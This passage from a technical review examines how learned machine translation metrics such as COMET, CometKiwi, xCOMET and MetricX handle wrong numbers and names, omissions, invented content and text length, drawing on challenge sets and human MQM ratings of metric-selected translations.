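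A second test by Freitag and colleagues is closer to a real candidate pool. It paired two different machine translations of a German sentence, one of which broke a handwritten rule for the feature under test. On names and terminology, COMET's τ was 0.44, meaning it scored the acceptable translation higher in about 72% of pairs. Of the 14 categories, COMET did worse only on punctuation and subordinate clauses. The lower figure only weakly supports the explanation that other differences outweigh the penalty, because the test used machine translations as references and didn't separate names from technical terms.

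### Possible causes

Amrhein and Sennrich suggest two reasons for COMET's low sensitivity to wrong numbers and names. The first is that such errors were too rare in its training data. They partly tested this by retraining COMET with added examples of these errors. The penalties rose, but the weakness didn't fully disappear, so rarity is probably part of the cause. The second is that human raters may not have penalized wrong numbers, in which case more ratings of the same kind would not help. They didn't check the ratings for this.

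They also suggest that XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, may give different numbers very similar vectors, and likewise for different rare names. Training on ratings may not separate these vectors enough. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) studied which words influence the scores of wmt22-comet-da, the 2022 version of COMET. They damaged correct Chinese–English translations and checked whether several explanation methods picked out the damaged words. The method that worked best for COMET on ordinary errors looks for words in the translation whose vectors have no close match in the reference. The explanations had trouble finding wrong numbers and names with COMET, but did better with UniTE, a metric that Rei and colleagues trained on the same data.

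Rei and colleagues propose that the difference comes from the architecture. COMET encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence containing "1987" and one containing "1978" may get similar vectors. UniTE encodes the sentences together, which lets the network compare the two years directly. Rei and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing only the architecture and measuring the penalties. They also didn't examine how COMET's regression layer combines the sentence vectors, though that layer could give a small difference between them a large weight.

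Tests of other language models give mixed support. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text embedding models, which turn whole sentences into vectors. Each model had to match a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, to one of two answers that differed only in the number. The models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better than chance with four-digit whole numbers. But this task requires a model to represent which number is larger, while a translation metric only needs to detect that two numbers differ.

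Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, that even simple word vectors accurately encode the size of numbers up to 1,000. BERT was less exact, which they connect with the way it splits words and numbers into pieces. XLM-RoBERTa also splits text this way.

In the WMT result on swapped numbers, COMET preferred the intact translation more than 99% of the time, so its vectors for different numbers can't be practically the same. Some of the difference must reach the regression layer. A more plausible version of the hypothesis is that this difference is small and the layer didn't learn to give it enough weight during training.

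Kim and colleagues also argue that the errors come from what metrics attend to, not from what their encoders can represent. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B a source sentence with a damaged reference and had it translate the source. Wrong names in the reference changed its output by only 1.4 points of translation edit rate, roughly the percentage of words that differ, while other kinds of damage changed it by 23 to 25 points. This is weak evidence about the metrics they tested, because a swapped name affects few words anyway and because xCOMET and MetricX are built on the older models XLM-RoBERTa and mT5, not on Qwen.

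COMET relies very little on the source sentence, which contains the right number even when the pseudo-references don't. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) kept good translations fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with one from another example. From German to English, COMET's score fell by 0.044 with the wrong source and by 0.462 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs they analysed, the wrong reference lowered the score more in 99.54% of cases. If an entirely unrelated source lowers the score so little, one number that disagrees with the source is unlikely to lower it much. This is also an inference, because they didn't test single numbers.

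A learned metric can be sensitive to wrong numbers and names. *xCOMET* (2023) reports median score drops of around 20 points for these errors with its largest model.

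## Planted negation, omission and invention errors

Translations can also drop a phrase, reverse a statement or add content that the source doesn't contain. The systematic evidence on how metrics handle these errors comes from challenge sets, in which researchers plant an error in a translation and check whether a metric scores the damaged version lower.

### How a challenge set works

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 test items in 146 language pairs. The items cover 68 types of error, from altered characters to mistakes that take general knowledge to notice. Each item consists of a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one.

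Amrhein and colleagues planted omissions by using a script to remove a phrase from the source sentence, then translating both the full and the shortened source with M2M100. In one pair, the full translation contains "a cruise to interesting cities on the Danube", while the other mentions only a cruise. They kept a pair only if deleting words from the full translation produced the shorter one, so the two differ only in the missing words. The metric receives the full source and its reference, and should score the full translation higher.

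They summarized the results with the τ statistic from WMT 2021, but counted a tie as a wrong preference. When the 2022 version of COMET scored the 999 omission items in 2023, for example, it ordered 910 pairs correctly and 89 wrongly:

τ = (910 − 89) / (910 + 89) = 0.822

A metric orders (τ + 1)/2 of the pairs correctly, here 91%. The results below use this percentage because it is easier to read than τ. Guessing gives 50%, or less if the guesses include ties.

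A metric's accuracy on challenge-set pairs doesn't show how often an error would win in a large candidate pool. CometKiwi ordered 96% of the omission pairs correctly. If a complete translation had a 96% chance of beating each of 20 translations that lack a phrase, and the 20 contests were independent, it would beat them all only 44% of the time. Real contests are not independent, since a complete translation with a high score tends to beat many rivals at once. This makes an omission less likely to win, as does the presence of several complete translations in most pools. Differences in wording, which the omission items exclude, can make an omission more likely to win.

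### Missing and added phrases

ACES tests additions with the same kind of pair in reverse. The metric receives the shortened source and a reference without the phrase, so the longer translation contains invented content. In *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) report results for the metrics from WMT 2022 and 2023. The table shows the percentage of pairs each 2023 metric ordered correctly. GEMBA-MQM prompts a GPT model to mark errors and computes a score from them.

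| Metric | Omissions | Additions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71 | 87 | 79 |
| chrF | 89 | 82 | 86 |
| BERTScore | 88 | 94 | 91 |
| BLEURT-20 | 91 | 72 | 81 |
| COMET-22 | 91 | 65 | 78 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 96 | 77 | 86 |
| CometKiwi-XXL (2023) | 91 | 68 | 80 |
| xCOMET-XL | 77 | 58 | 68 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 71 | 44 | 57 |
| MetricX-23 | 78 | 49 | 64 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 64 | 52 | 58 |
| Random scores | 44 | 44 | 44 |

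Most learned metrics did well on omissions, but all of them did worse on additions, a pattern that a preference for longer translations would produce. A metric that always preferred the longer translation would get 100% on omissions and 0% on additions, so a high omission score alone doesn't show that a metric detects missing phrases. Averaging the two columns cancels such a preference. On that average, COMET-22 does about as well as BLEU, and xCOMET-XXL is not far above chance.

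BLEU, chrF and BERTScore have an advantage on additions because the added phrase matches nothing in the reference. COMET-22 and MetricX-23 had the same reference but benefited less from it. In just over half of the items, MetricX-23 gave the translation with the invented phrase an equal or better score than the one without it. GEMBA-MQM's low figures may partly reflect ties. If the model marks no error in either translation, both get the same score and the item counts as a failure.

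The type of human rating in the training data also affects which planted errors a metric detects. Amrhein and colleagues tested two versions of the 2022 MetricX, one trained only on DA scores and one trained on both DA and MQM scores. In the larger model, adding MQM scores raised the share of correct choices from 77% to 86% for small inventions such as wrong numbers and names, but lowered it from 92% to 77% for omissions and from 65% to 45% for additions. The smaller model changed in the same directions.

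### Wrong names in different wording

Amrhein and colleagues considered the WMT 2021 test on swapped numbers too simple and built tests for numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. In one item, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", and the error replaces Madonna with "Garza".

| Level | Good translation | Incorrect translation |
|---|---|---|
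| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Garza were influences on the album. |
| 2 | Same as level 1 | Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album. |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | Same as level 2 |

At level 3, the incorrect translation repeats the reference except for one word, while the good translation shares little of its wording. To rank the good translation higher, a metric has to give the wrong name more weight than all the differences in phrasing. Level 3 is closer than level 1 to the choice a decoder faces.

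Amrhein and colleagues combined these items with other small inventions: wrong dates, wrong units, nonsense words, and wrong words found in real machine translations. Averaged over these error types, the 2020 version of COMET ordered 51% of pairs correctly, which is close to chance. BLEURT-20 reached 57%, COMET-22 73%, and CometKiwi 75%, while the larger MetricX trained on MQM scores reached 86%. BLEU ordered only 29% correctly and chrF 43%.

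BLEU responded strongly to wrong numbers in the sensitivity analysis, where the wording stayed fixed. In many ACES items, however, the incorrect translation shares the reference's wording, and BLEU rewards that overlap more than it penalizes the error. Moghe and colleagues conclude that reference-based learned metrics also reward surface overlap, though less than BLEU does. In MBR decoding, a faulty candidate could likewise score higher if pseudo-references share its phrasing.

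### Weak use of the source

A metric that checked translations closely against the source could catch many of these errors whatever the reference. ACES tests whether metrics do this by using ambiguous references. In one item, the manager in the German source fires "die Bäckerin", a female baker. The English reference has only "the baker", and the metric has to score "the female baker" above "the male baker".

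If a metric ignored the source, it would make the same choice whether the source named a woman or a man, and its two success rates would add up to about 100%. These are the rates for occupations that people stereotypically associate with men:

| Metric | Source names a woman | Source names a man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2020) | 19% | 89% | 108% |
| COMET-22 | 97% | 69% | 166% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 98% | 97% | 195% |

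The 2020 version of COMET usually scored "male" higher, and the source rarely changed that. The source affected COMET-22's scores much more, and CometKiwi, which uses no reference, almost always scored the option that matched the source higher. The eight tests also cover ambiguous words, such as "stock" (broth or shares) and "since" (time or cause). Averaged over all eight, accuracy was 55% for the 2020 COMET, 67% for COMET-22 and 84% for CometKiwi.

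The result for the 2020 version fits Gain and colleagues' finding that an unrelated source barely lowers COMET's score. But removing the reference doesn't necessarily make a metric use the source well. COMET-QE, an earlier QE metric, averaged 51% on the same eight tests because it too tended to score one answer higher regardless of the source.

### Reversed statements

There is less direct evidence on negation. ACES has no category for an added or missing "not", and its closest test uses antonyms. For the reference "I hated every bit of school!", the good translation has "loathed" and the incorrect one has "loved".

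Moghe and colleagues report these items together with others that need general knowledge, such as recognizing that a labrador is a kind of dog. In the 2023 results, MetricX-23 ordered the translations correctly for 88% of the items in this group, xCOMET-XXL for 75% and COMET-22 for 69%. BLEU got 12%, probably in large part because of ties. For example, neither "loathed" nor "loved" matches "hated", so BLEU gives both translations the same score and the item counts as wrong. The group is too mixed to show how well any of these metrics handles reversed meaning.

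*DEMETR* (2022) tests metrics with about 31,000 English translations from ten languages. Its 35 kinds of edit cover meaning, syntax and word forms, and are graded as minor, major or critical. Each edited translation differs from the original in only one respect, and human annotators checked every item, unlike in ACES. Moghe and colleagues note that the metrics' performance varied considerably between error types on DEMETR too, and that often no single metric did best. Neither dataset involves decoding, so it is still unknown how often a decoder would choose a reversed statement over a correct one.

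### Locating the error

A metric might score the correct translation above the incorrect one for the wrong reason, such as the edit making the sentence less natural. To test whether metrics can identify the error itself, Moghe and colleagues extended ACES into Span-ACES, which marks the erroneous words in each incorrect translation. Scripts marked 34,514 of the items and people marked the rest. In a trial with 100 items, four annotators all marked the same words for 82% of the errors, so people can do the task.

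The metrics did much worse. The best F1 score among those Moghe and colleagues tested was 26.9 out of 100. They tested xCOMET-XL, GEMBA-MQM, and versions of COMET-22 and UniTE adapted to use the word-matching method that Rei and colleagues had used to trace COMET's scores to individual words.

This method is also poorly suited to omissions, because it assigns values to words in the translation and an omission leaves no word to flag. Span-ACES marks the gap with an empty span, but such a detector can at best flag the words next to the gap.

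### Omissions and inventions in real translations

Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than those that translation models make. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues therefore had people annotate hallucinations and omissions in machine translations, both for the whole sentence and word by word. According to *OTTAWA* (2024), the set contains 2,865 translations in 18 directions. Sixteen directions pair English with Arabic, Russian, Spanish, German, Mandarin, Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, and the other two pair Spanish with Yoruba. Each translation has separate labels for hallucination and omission, each graded none, small, partial or full.

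The grades matter because a translation that has nothing to do with its source is easier to detect than one that leaves out a clause. The range of languages matters too, because when Dale and colleagues retested existing detection methods, conclusions drawn from a single language pair largely did not hold across the full set.

In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used HalOmi to test how well metric scores correlate with the human labels. They calculated each correlation twice, with and without the translations that have partial omissions. The table shows correlations multiplied by 100.

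| Signal | All translations | Without partial omissions | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 54.27 | 65.87 | 11.60 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 62.42 | 73.14 | 10.78 |
| Coverage | 71.74 | 79.69 | 7.95 |
| SAC | 71.22 | 78.54 | 7.32 |

The two xCOMET correlations actually differ by 10.72. For the coverage score, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash estimates how much of the source content a translation keeps. For SAC, GPT-4o-mini sorts translations into four levels of agreement with the source.

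Wang and colleagues treat the drops of 11.60 and 10.78 points as evidence of a blind spot for partial omissions. They were also promoting SAC, a signal they had designed to correct CometKiwi-XXL's scores during training. SAC's own correlation dropped by 7.32 points, only about 4 points less than the correlations of the two learned metrics. Some drop is expected for any signal, because intermediate cases are harder to grade than extreme ones.

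CometKiwi and xCOMET also have lower correlations overall partly because they score general quality. They should give a complete but clumsy translation a low score, which lowers their correlation with labels that record only omissions, even if the metrics are working as intended.

On average, both metrics do penalize partial omissions. CometKiwi-XXL averaged 64.3 for translations without an omission, 36.1 for those with a partial one and 9.4 for those with a full one. The averages for xCOMET-XXL were 79.5, 52.9 and 16.1. Some of this decline may come from other errors, which are common in translations that omit content. For hallucinations, including the partial cases lowered the correlations by only 3.48 and 2.88 points, so partial omissions appear harder for these metrics than partial hallucinations.

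An average penalty doesn't prevent a single omission from winning. One German source that Wang and colleagues discuss asks people to recycle "nur restentleerte Gebinde", meaning only containers that are completely empty. Two translations competed:

| Translation | CometKiwi-XXL | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Disposal: Please submit emptied containers for recycling. | 69.38 | 85.52 |
| Disposal: Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling. | 45.48 | 87.96 |

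Both translations leave out "completely", but the first also leaves out "only", which turns a restriction into a general request. CometKiwi-XXL scores the first almost 24 points higher, probably because "contribute to recycling" in the second is awkward. QE reranking with CometKiwi-XXL would therefore choose the less complete translation, while xCOMET-XXL ranks the two correctly by a small margin. Wang and colleagues selected this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

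### The 2025 evaluation task

Invented content was still a problem for QE metrics in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDrift, a challenge set of 3,326 items in three language pairs. Its translations begin faithfully and then continue with fluent text unsupported by the source. A language model wrote the continuations, which vary in length and in how closely they stay on topic. CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy, another learned metric, often gave these translations high scores, so the failures on ACES additions were not limited to short phrases or to metrics from 2023.

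Another 2025 challenge set, MSLC25, included an empty translation, which is the most extreme omission, and some metrics gave it unexpected scores. A third, GAMBIT+, took sources that don't specify a worker's gender and paired translations of them that differ only in gender. The two versions should get nearly the same score, but every metric in the analysis showed a significant difference. The average gap was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for UvA-MT, which is based on a large language model (LLM).

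LLM-based metrics have improved since Moghe and colleagues tested them on ACES. The LLMs they prompted, including LLaMA 2 and an early GPT model, did worse than metrics that count overlapping words, but those models are now several generations old. By 2025, strong LLM-based metrics ranked translation systems better than the other metrics.

They did less well at comparing translations of the same source sentence, which is the comparison a decoder makes. Three metrics not trained on human ratings filled the top three groups: chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which, like BERTScore, compares vectors from a pretrained language model. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising, and suspect that longer texts, new languages and the switch to ESA ratings contributed. The result also depends on how the LLM is used. In tests by Wu and colleagues, pairwise comparisons by an LLM did better than CometKiwi and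 MetricX.

Locating errors remained difficult in 2025, this time with errors that people had marked in real translations. The organizers calculated F1 from the marked characters across all texts. The best submission, GemSpanEval, scored 13.5 out of 100, xCOMET-XXL scored 12.6, and AIP, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 11.6. A second human annotator scored 47.5. When the organizers averaged F1 over individual segments instead, AIP scored higher than xCOMET-XXL (30.3 against 16.1), and the second annotator scored 71.6.

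The gap between metrics and human annotators varied greatly by language. From English to Maasai, the second annotator scored 93.4 on the first measure and GemSpanEval scored 35.4. From English to Chinese, the second annotator scored only 12.3 and AIP scored 8.9. When two annotators mark such different errors, a metric's low score is weak evidence that it missed anything serious.

For 2026, WMT again invited challenge sets for its evaluation task and added a subtask on detecting error-free segments. A metric can rank an intact translation above a damaged one without detecting the error, but the new subtask requires it to classify each translation separately as error-free or not.

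## Scores that depend on length

Dropping or adding a phrase also changes a translation's length, so a metric that responds to length can appear to respond to missing or invented content. The score may fall as a passage gets longer, even if all the added text is correct, or the shorter of two equally good translations may score higher. Only the second effect directly influences which candidate a decoder chooses, because the decoder compares translations of the same source.

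To see why, split the score of a translation h of a source x into three parts:

score(x, h) = quality(x, h) − a(x) − b(x, h)

Here a(x) is a penalty that depends only on the length of the source, and b(x, h) is a penalty that depends on the length of the translation. All candidates in a pool translate the same source, so a(x) lowers their scores equally and doesn't affect which one is chosen. It matters when developers compare scores across texts, such as when they keep only training data that scores above 80. Such a filter could discard a long passage even though it would keep each of its sentences on its own.

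Longer sources don't seem to make it harder for metrics to compare translations. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023), Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues built paragraphs from up to ten rated sentences. As the paragraphs grew, nearly all the metrics they tested, including COMET-22, agreed more often with human raters about which translation was better, probably because random errors in the scores averaged out.

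QE reranking also works on longer texts, but less well on the longest ones. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) reranked 32 candidate translations per document between English and Japanese. When they applied CometKiwi to a few sentences at a time, BLEURT scores rose by 5.09 points on average, but by only 2.34 for documents of 512 to 1,024 tokens. The gains held steady up to about 256 source tokens and then shrank. Mrozinski and colleagues attribute the decline to the 512-token input limit of most of the metrics. BLEURT has the same limit, so its figure for the longest documents is uncertain.

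### Adding correct text to a passage

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects of length on QE metrics in *Penalizing Length*. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper except where noted.

The study's texts came from WMT24++, a set of professional translations from English that translators had also post-edited, often rewriting them completely. The ten target languages were German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese. The study took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and built five passages from them: the first segment alone, the first two together, and so on up to all five. It excluded documents whose five segments totalled more than 500 tokens.

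The table shows how far the average score fell between one segment and five, on a scale from 0 to 100. MetricX-24 QE is the 2024 version of MetricX used without a reference. AutoMQM has a language model list the errors in a translation and computes a score from them.

| QE metric | Drop, lowest to highest language |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 |
| AutoMQM, fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 | 1.7–5.3 |
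| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5–9.3 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 |

On average, all six metrics scored the longer passages lower in all ten languages. On this scale, a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20, so four extra segments of good text lowered the MetricX-24 QE score by as much as one or two minor errors would. With this metric, 80% of the 472 documents scored lower with five segments than with one. The share ranged from 69% in Arabic to 91% in Japanese.

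### Does longer text simply contain more errors?

MQM adds up penalties, so a translator who makes one small error every few sentences gets a worse total on a longer passage. A metric trained on such totals should also give longer passages worse scores. But Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops in score, which reach 13.5 points, are far too large to come from occasional small errors.

That answer is convincing for Qwen3-8B but less so for the learned metrics. MetricX-24 QE's drop, spread over the four added segments, equals a quarter to a half of a minor error per segment. Even the more lenient raters in Kocmi and colleagues' repeated MQM campaign marked about one error for every two segments of machine translation. Post-edited human translations should contain fewer errors, but a strict rater might still find a minor one in every third or fourth segment.

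More human ratings might not settle this, because raters seldom agree on which long translations are free of errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared separate rounds of human annotation on WMT 2023 translations, most of them long. Agreement on which segments had no errors reached an F1 score of only 0.10 out of 1. Almaghout and colleagues think this is because annotators disagree about whether a subtle imperfection counts as a minor error.

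Planted errors provide some evidence against the objection. Zhang and colleagues inserted one error into the first segment of German and Chinese passages, then added the same correct segments as before. If MetricX-24 QE had been adding up real faults in the later segments, those faults should have changed the score about as much as they did without the planted error. This held when the planted error was minor, but when it was major, the score changed less as the passage grew. The metric may rely on length mainly when it finds no clear error, or it may respond less to further faults once a score is low. The fine-tuned AutoMQM showed no consistent pattern.

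Another experiment seems to show the opposite for language models used as judges. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Claude models real translations containing errors. The models read them as short segments, as whole documents and in groups of five documents, with average lengths of 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens. They found fewer errors in total when the texts were longer, and two of the three also ranked translation systems less accurately. One likely reason is that chat models tend to keep their answers short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when it listed the errors in a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when it listed them segment by segment.

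The two results are compatible. A judge that wrongly marks one error in each of five correct segments might mark three when it reads them together. The longer passage then scores lower than a single segment, even though the judge marked fewer errors than when it read the five separately. The same judge can therefore score a correct passage too low and a long document full of errors too high.

### Choosing between equally good paraphrases

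To test for a preference between translations of the same source, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs that differed in length but not in quality. For passages of 200 to 500 tokens, they had the language model Qwen3.5-9B write five paraphrases of each reference translation, then used MetricX to score the paraphrases against the reference. They kept the two best paraphrases if their scores differed by 0.1 to 1 point, which left 1,851 pairs.

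Two professional bilingual annotators per language pair then assessed both versions under MQM without being told which was shorter. The test kept only the 1,759 pairs whose versions both annotators judged equal in quality. The table gives the percentage of these pairs in which each metric scored the shorter version higher, counting a tie as half, with the range across the ten languages in brackets. A metric with no length bias would get 50%.

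| QE metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4 (47.3–63.7) | 51.9 (44.0–63.2) |
| CometKiwi | 50.4 (41.8–57.5) | 60.4 (50.0–75.7) |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4 (42.4–59.3) | 53.5 (46.3–68.1) |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 (37.5–65.3) | 51.4 (43.5–60.9) |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 49.9 (42.4–54.9) | 48.9 (42.5–56.0) |
| AutoMQM, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 (35.3–43.9) | 42.2 (34.6–50.0) |

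Most of these preferences are small. If the pairs are split about evenly between the two directions, chance could move an average by about 3 points either way. The clear results are that MetricX-24 QE favours shorter translations from English, CometKiwi favours shorter translations into English, and Gemini-2.5-Flash favours longer translations in both directions. CometKiwi's 50.4% from English and MetricX's 51.9% into English could be due to chance.

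The figures for single languages are even less certain. Each is based on around 90 pairs, or fewer for Llama and Qwen, whose output often could not be parsed, so chance could move it by 10 points or more. An earlier version of the paper used a different set of pairs and got very different results for some languages. From Hindi to English, MetricX-24 QE scored the shorter translation higher 76% of the time in the earlier paper and 49% in the revised one. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the preferences and how much text naturally expands in translation between two languages.

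A large drop on joined passages doesn't predict a preference for short translations. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop of the six metrics but showed no preference between shorter and longer paraphrases. Neither CometKiwi nor MetricX-24 QE preferred longer text here, so such a preference probably doesn't explain why learned metrics did better on omissions than on additions in ACES, at least for CometKiwi.

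Like the WMT test on swapped numbers, the paraphrase test doesn't show how large a quality difference the preference could outweigh. But even a slight preference can matter more in a large candidate pool. Suppose a pool holds 50 short and 50 long candidates of equal quality, their scores are normally distributed, and a short candidate outscores a long one 56.4% of the time. The top scorer would then be short about 64% of the time, because a small average advantage has more effect among the highest scores. Quality differences among real candidates would weaken this effect.

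These results may not fully apply to decoding, because the pairs were paraphrases of long passages, whereas a decoder often chooses among sampled translations of one sentence. The versions in each pair may also have differed slightly in quality, since the filter allowed a gap of up to one MetricX point. Both annotators accepted 95% of the pairs as equal, which is high given how much annotators usually disagree, so they may have missed small differences.

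### Too few long examples without errors

To find out why MetricX-24 QE gives longer passages lower scores, Zhang and colleagues examined its training data and found very few long translations without errors. This is partly because a passage has an MQM penalty of zero only if every sentence in it does. For example, if 70% of sentences were error-free and errors occurred independently, only 17% of five-sentence passages would be error-free. A network trained on such data can learn to penalize longer text more, which fits the data on average but wrongly penalizes long translations that are good.

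This diagnosis covers only MetricX. It can't directly explain the drops with Llama, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Zhang and colleagues prompted those models with a few worked examples rather than training them on these ratings.

If the training data are the cause, a larger network should learn the same misleading rule, and the revised paper concludes that larger models don't reliably reduce the effect. But the earlier version reported that larger models clearly reduced the effect without removing it. From one segment to five, the predicted penalty rose by 4.16 points on MetricX's 25-point scale for the Large model, 2.61 for XL and 1.47 for XXL. Size helped less with the preference for shorter paraphrases. Among pairs that differed in length by at least 15%, the Large model scored the shorter version better 62.5% of the time, XL 56.5% and XXL 57.8%.

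Giving the metric a reference also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the drop in score as joined passages get longer. Zhang and colleagues found this by testing MetricX-24 with only the source, only the reference, and both. They suggest that the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Pseudo-references might do the same in MBR decoding, but the experiment didn't include them. Even with references, a metric such as BLEU can favour short output.

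### Training on errors per unit of length

To test their diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of MetricX to predict error density instead of the total penalty. With R as the human penalty and |h| as the length of the translation, the network learns

D(x, h) = R(x, h) / |h|

and its prediction is multiplied by |h| afterwards to recover a total. A long translation with a few minor errors then has a training target close to that of a flawless one, so length by itself gives the network less reason to predict a high value.

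The predicted scores for texts of different lengths then followed nearly the same distribution, as the human scores did. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with joined passages, the new model's scores changed less than the original's, but only for passages of more than three segments, so the repair only partly fixed the problem it targeted.

The change had little effect on overall accuracy. When the two models compared translations of single sentences, agreement with human ratings was 58.81% for the original and 58.87% for the new one. For texts of up to 2,000 tokens, where an improvement would have been most useful, agreement fell from 74.53% to 73.09%.

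Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the paraphrase test with this model, so its effect on choosing candidates is unknown. It may not help, because if the network predicts the same density for two paraphrases, multiplying by length gives the longer one the larger penalty. Scoring by density alone would instead reward extra words, since the 5 points for a major error come to 0.10 per word in a 50-word translation but 0.083 in a 60-word one.

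Another approach is to train on longer examples. In *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation*, Ul Haq, Osuji and colleagues (2025) joined rated sentences and used a weighted average of their scores as the target, so a passage doesn't get a worse target just for being longer. Their COMET-based metrics correlated better with human ratings than ones trained only on short segments. Deutsch and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained a metric on paragraphs in 2023. Neither result shows whether longer training examples reduce a bias toward shorter candidates, because a metric can agree better with human ratings overall and still have that bias.

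Length effects matter more now that evaluation uses longer texts. In 2025, WMT's mteval subtask replaced short segments with long, multi-sentence units. Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25 for that year's competition on a different language model, Gemma 3, so the measurements of MetricX-24 may not apply to the newer metric.

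## What human raters find in metric-selected translations

People who read the translations a metric has selected can find errors that researchers did not anticipate, whereas challenge sets and matched paraphrases test the metric on faults picked in advance. MQM suits this purpose because raters label each error by type, which can show whether a decoder reduces one kind of error while adding another.

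### Early ratings of BLEURT and COMET selections

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in beam search output and in the translations that BLEURT selected from 1,000 samples. For English to German, major mistranslations fell from 70 in the beam search output to 58 in BLEURT's selections, omissions from 18 to 7, and awkward phrasings from 66 to 46. Terms that didn't suit the context fell by about a third. The two outputs differed most in these categories, which include errors of accuracy as well as style.

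Reranking the same samples with two early QE metrics, the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, gave worse results. Some of the selected translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to the fact that QE reranking doesn't check each translation against the other samples.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested a reranker that combined four QE metrics, with weights tuned to raise the COMET score. From English to German, the selected translations had far fewer errors of register, such as pronouns that were too formal or too casual, but more wrong word choices. From English to Russian, wrong word choices fell by about half, with almost no increase in other errors. The Russian translations had more room to improve, since ordinary beam search scored 79.8 for Russian and 95.7 for German on a version of MQM where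 100 is perfect.

### Six language pairs in 2024

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) give the most detailed breakdown in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model that is now several generations old. Raters then marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam.

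Choosing translations by one learned metric generally didn't beat greedy decoding. The six pairs gave 24 such comparisons, some with versions of COMET built for African or Indian languages. The total penalty was significantly worse than greedy decoding's in six comparisons and significantly better in none.

The table gives average penalty points per segment for the two pairs with the most metrics, and lower is better. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

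| Chosen by | Chinese–English: fluency | accuracy | other | English–German: fluency | accuracy | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.42 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| MetricX | 0.28 | 2.57 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.24 | 2.54 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 1.42 | 0.51 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.39 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.68 |
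| COMET-22 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.58 |

From Chinese to English, all five metrics selected more fluent but less accurate translations. With MetricX, the accuracy penalty rose by 0.85 points, equivalent to one extra major error in every six segments. The fluency penalty fell by only 0.14. From English to German, accuracy got worse with all five metrics, while fluency improved with only two.

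In the other four languages, fluency got worse in 13 of 14 comparisons, so the gain in fluency was limited to the high-resource pairs. Across all six pairs, accuracy was worse than with greedy decoding in 20 of the 24 comparisons, better in three and equal in one.

These counts are more informative than the significance marks in the paper's breakdown by error type, which seem to have been copied from the total scores. Within a language pair, each system has the same mark in every row. In the combined results, one fluency score of 0.30 is marked p < 0.001, although greedy decoding scored 0.29. The marks therefore can't show whether a change in accuracy alone was significant.

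Accuracy also varied by the kind of text:

| Text | Greedy decoding | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English news | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.14 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 1.23 | 2.36 | 2.24 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.38 | 2.19 | 1.88 |
| English–German news | 0.65 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| English–German user reviews | 2.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| English–German Mastodon posts | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
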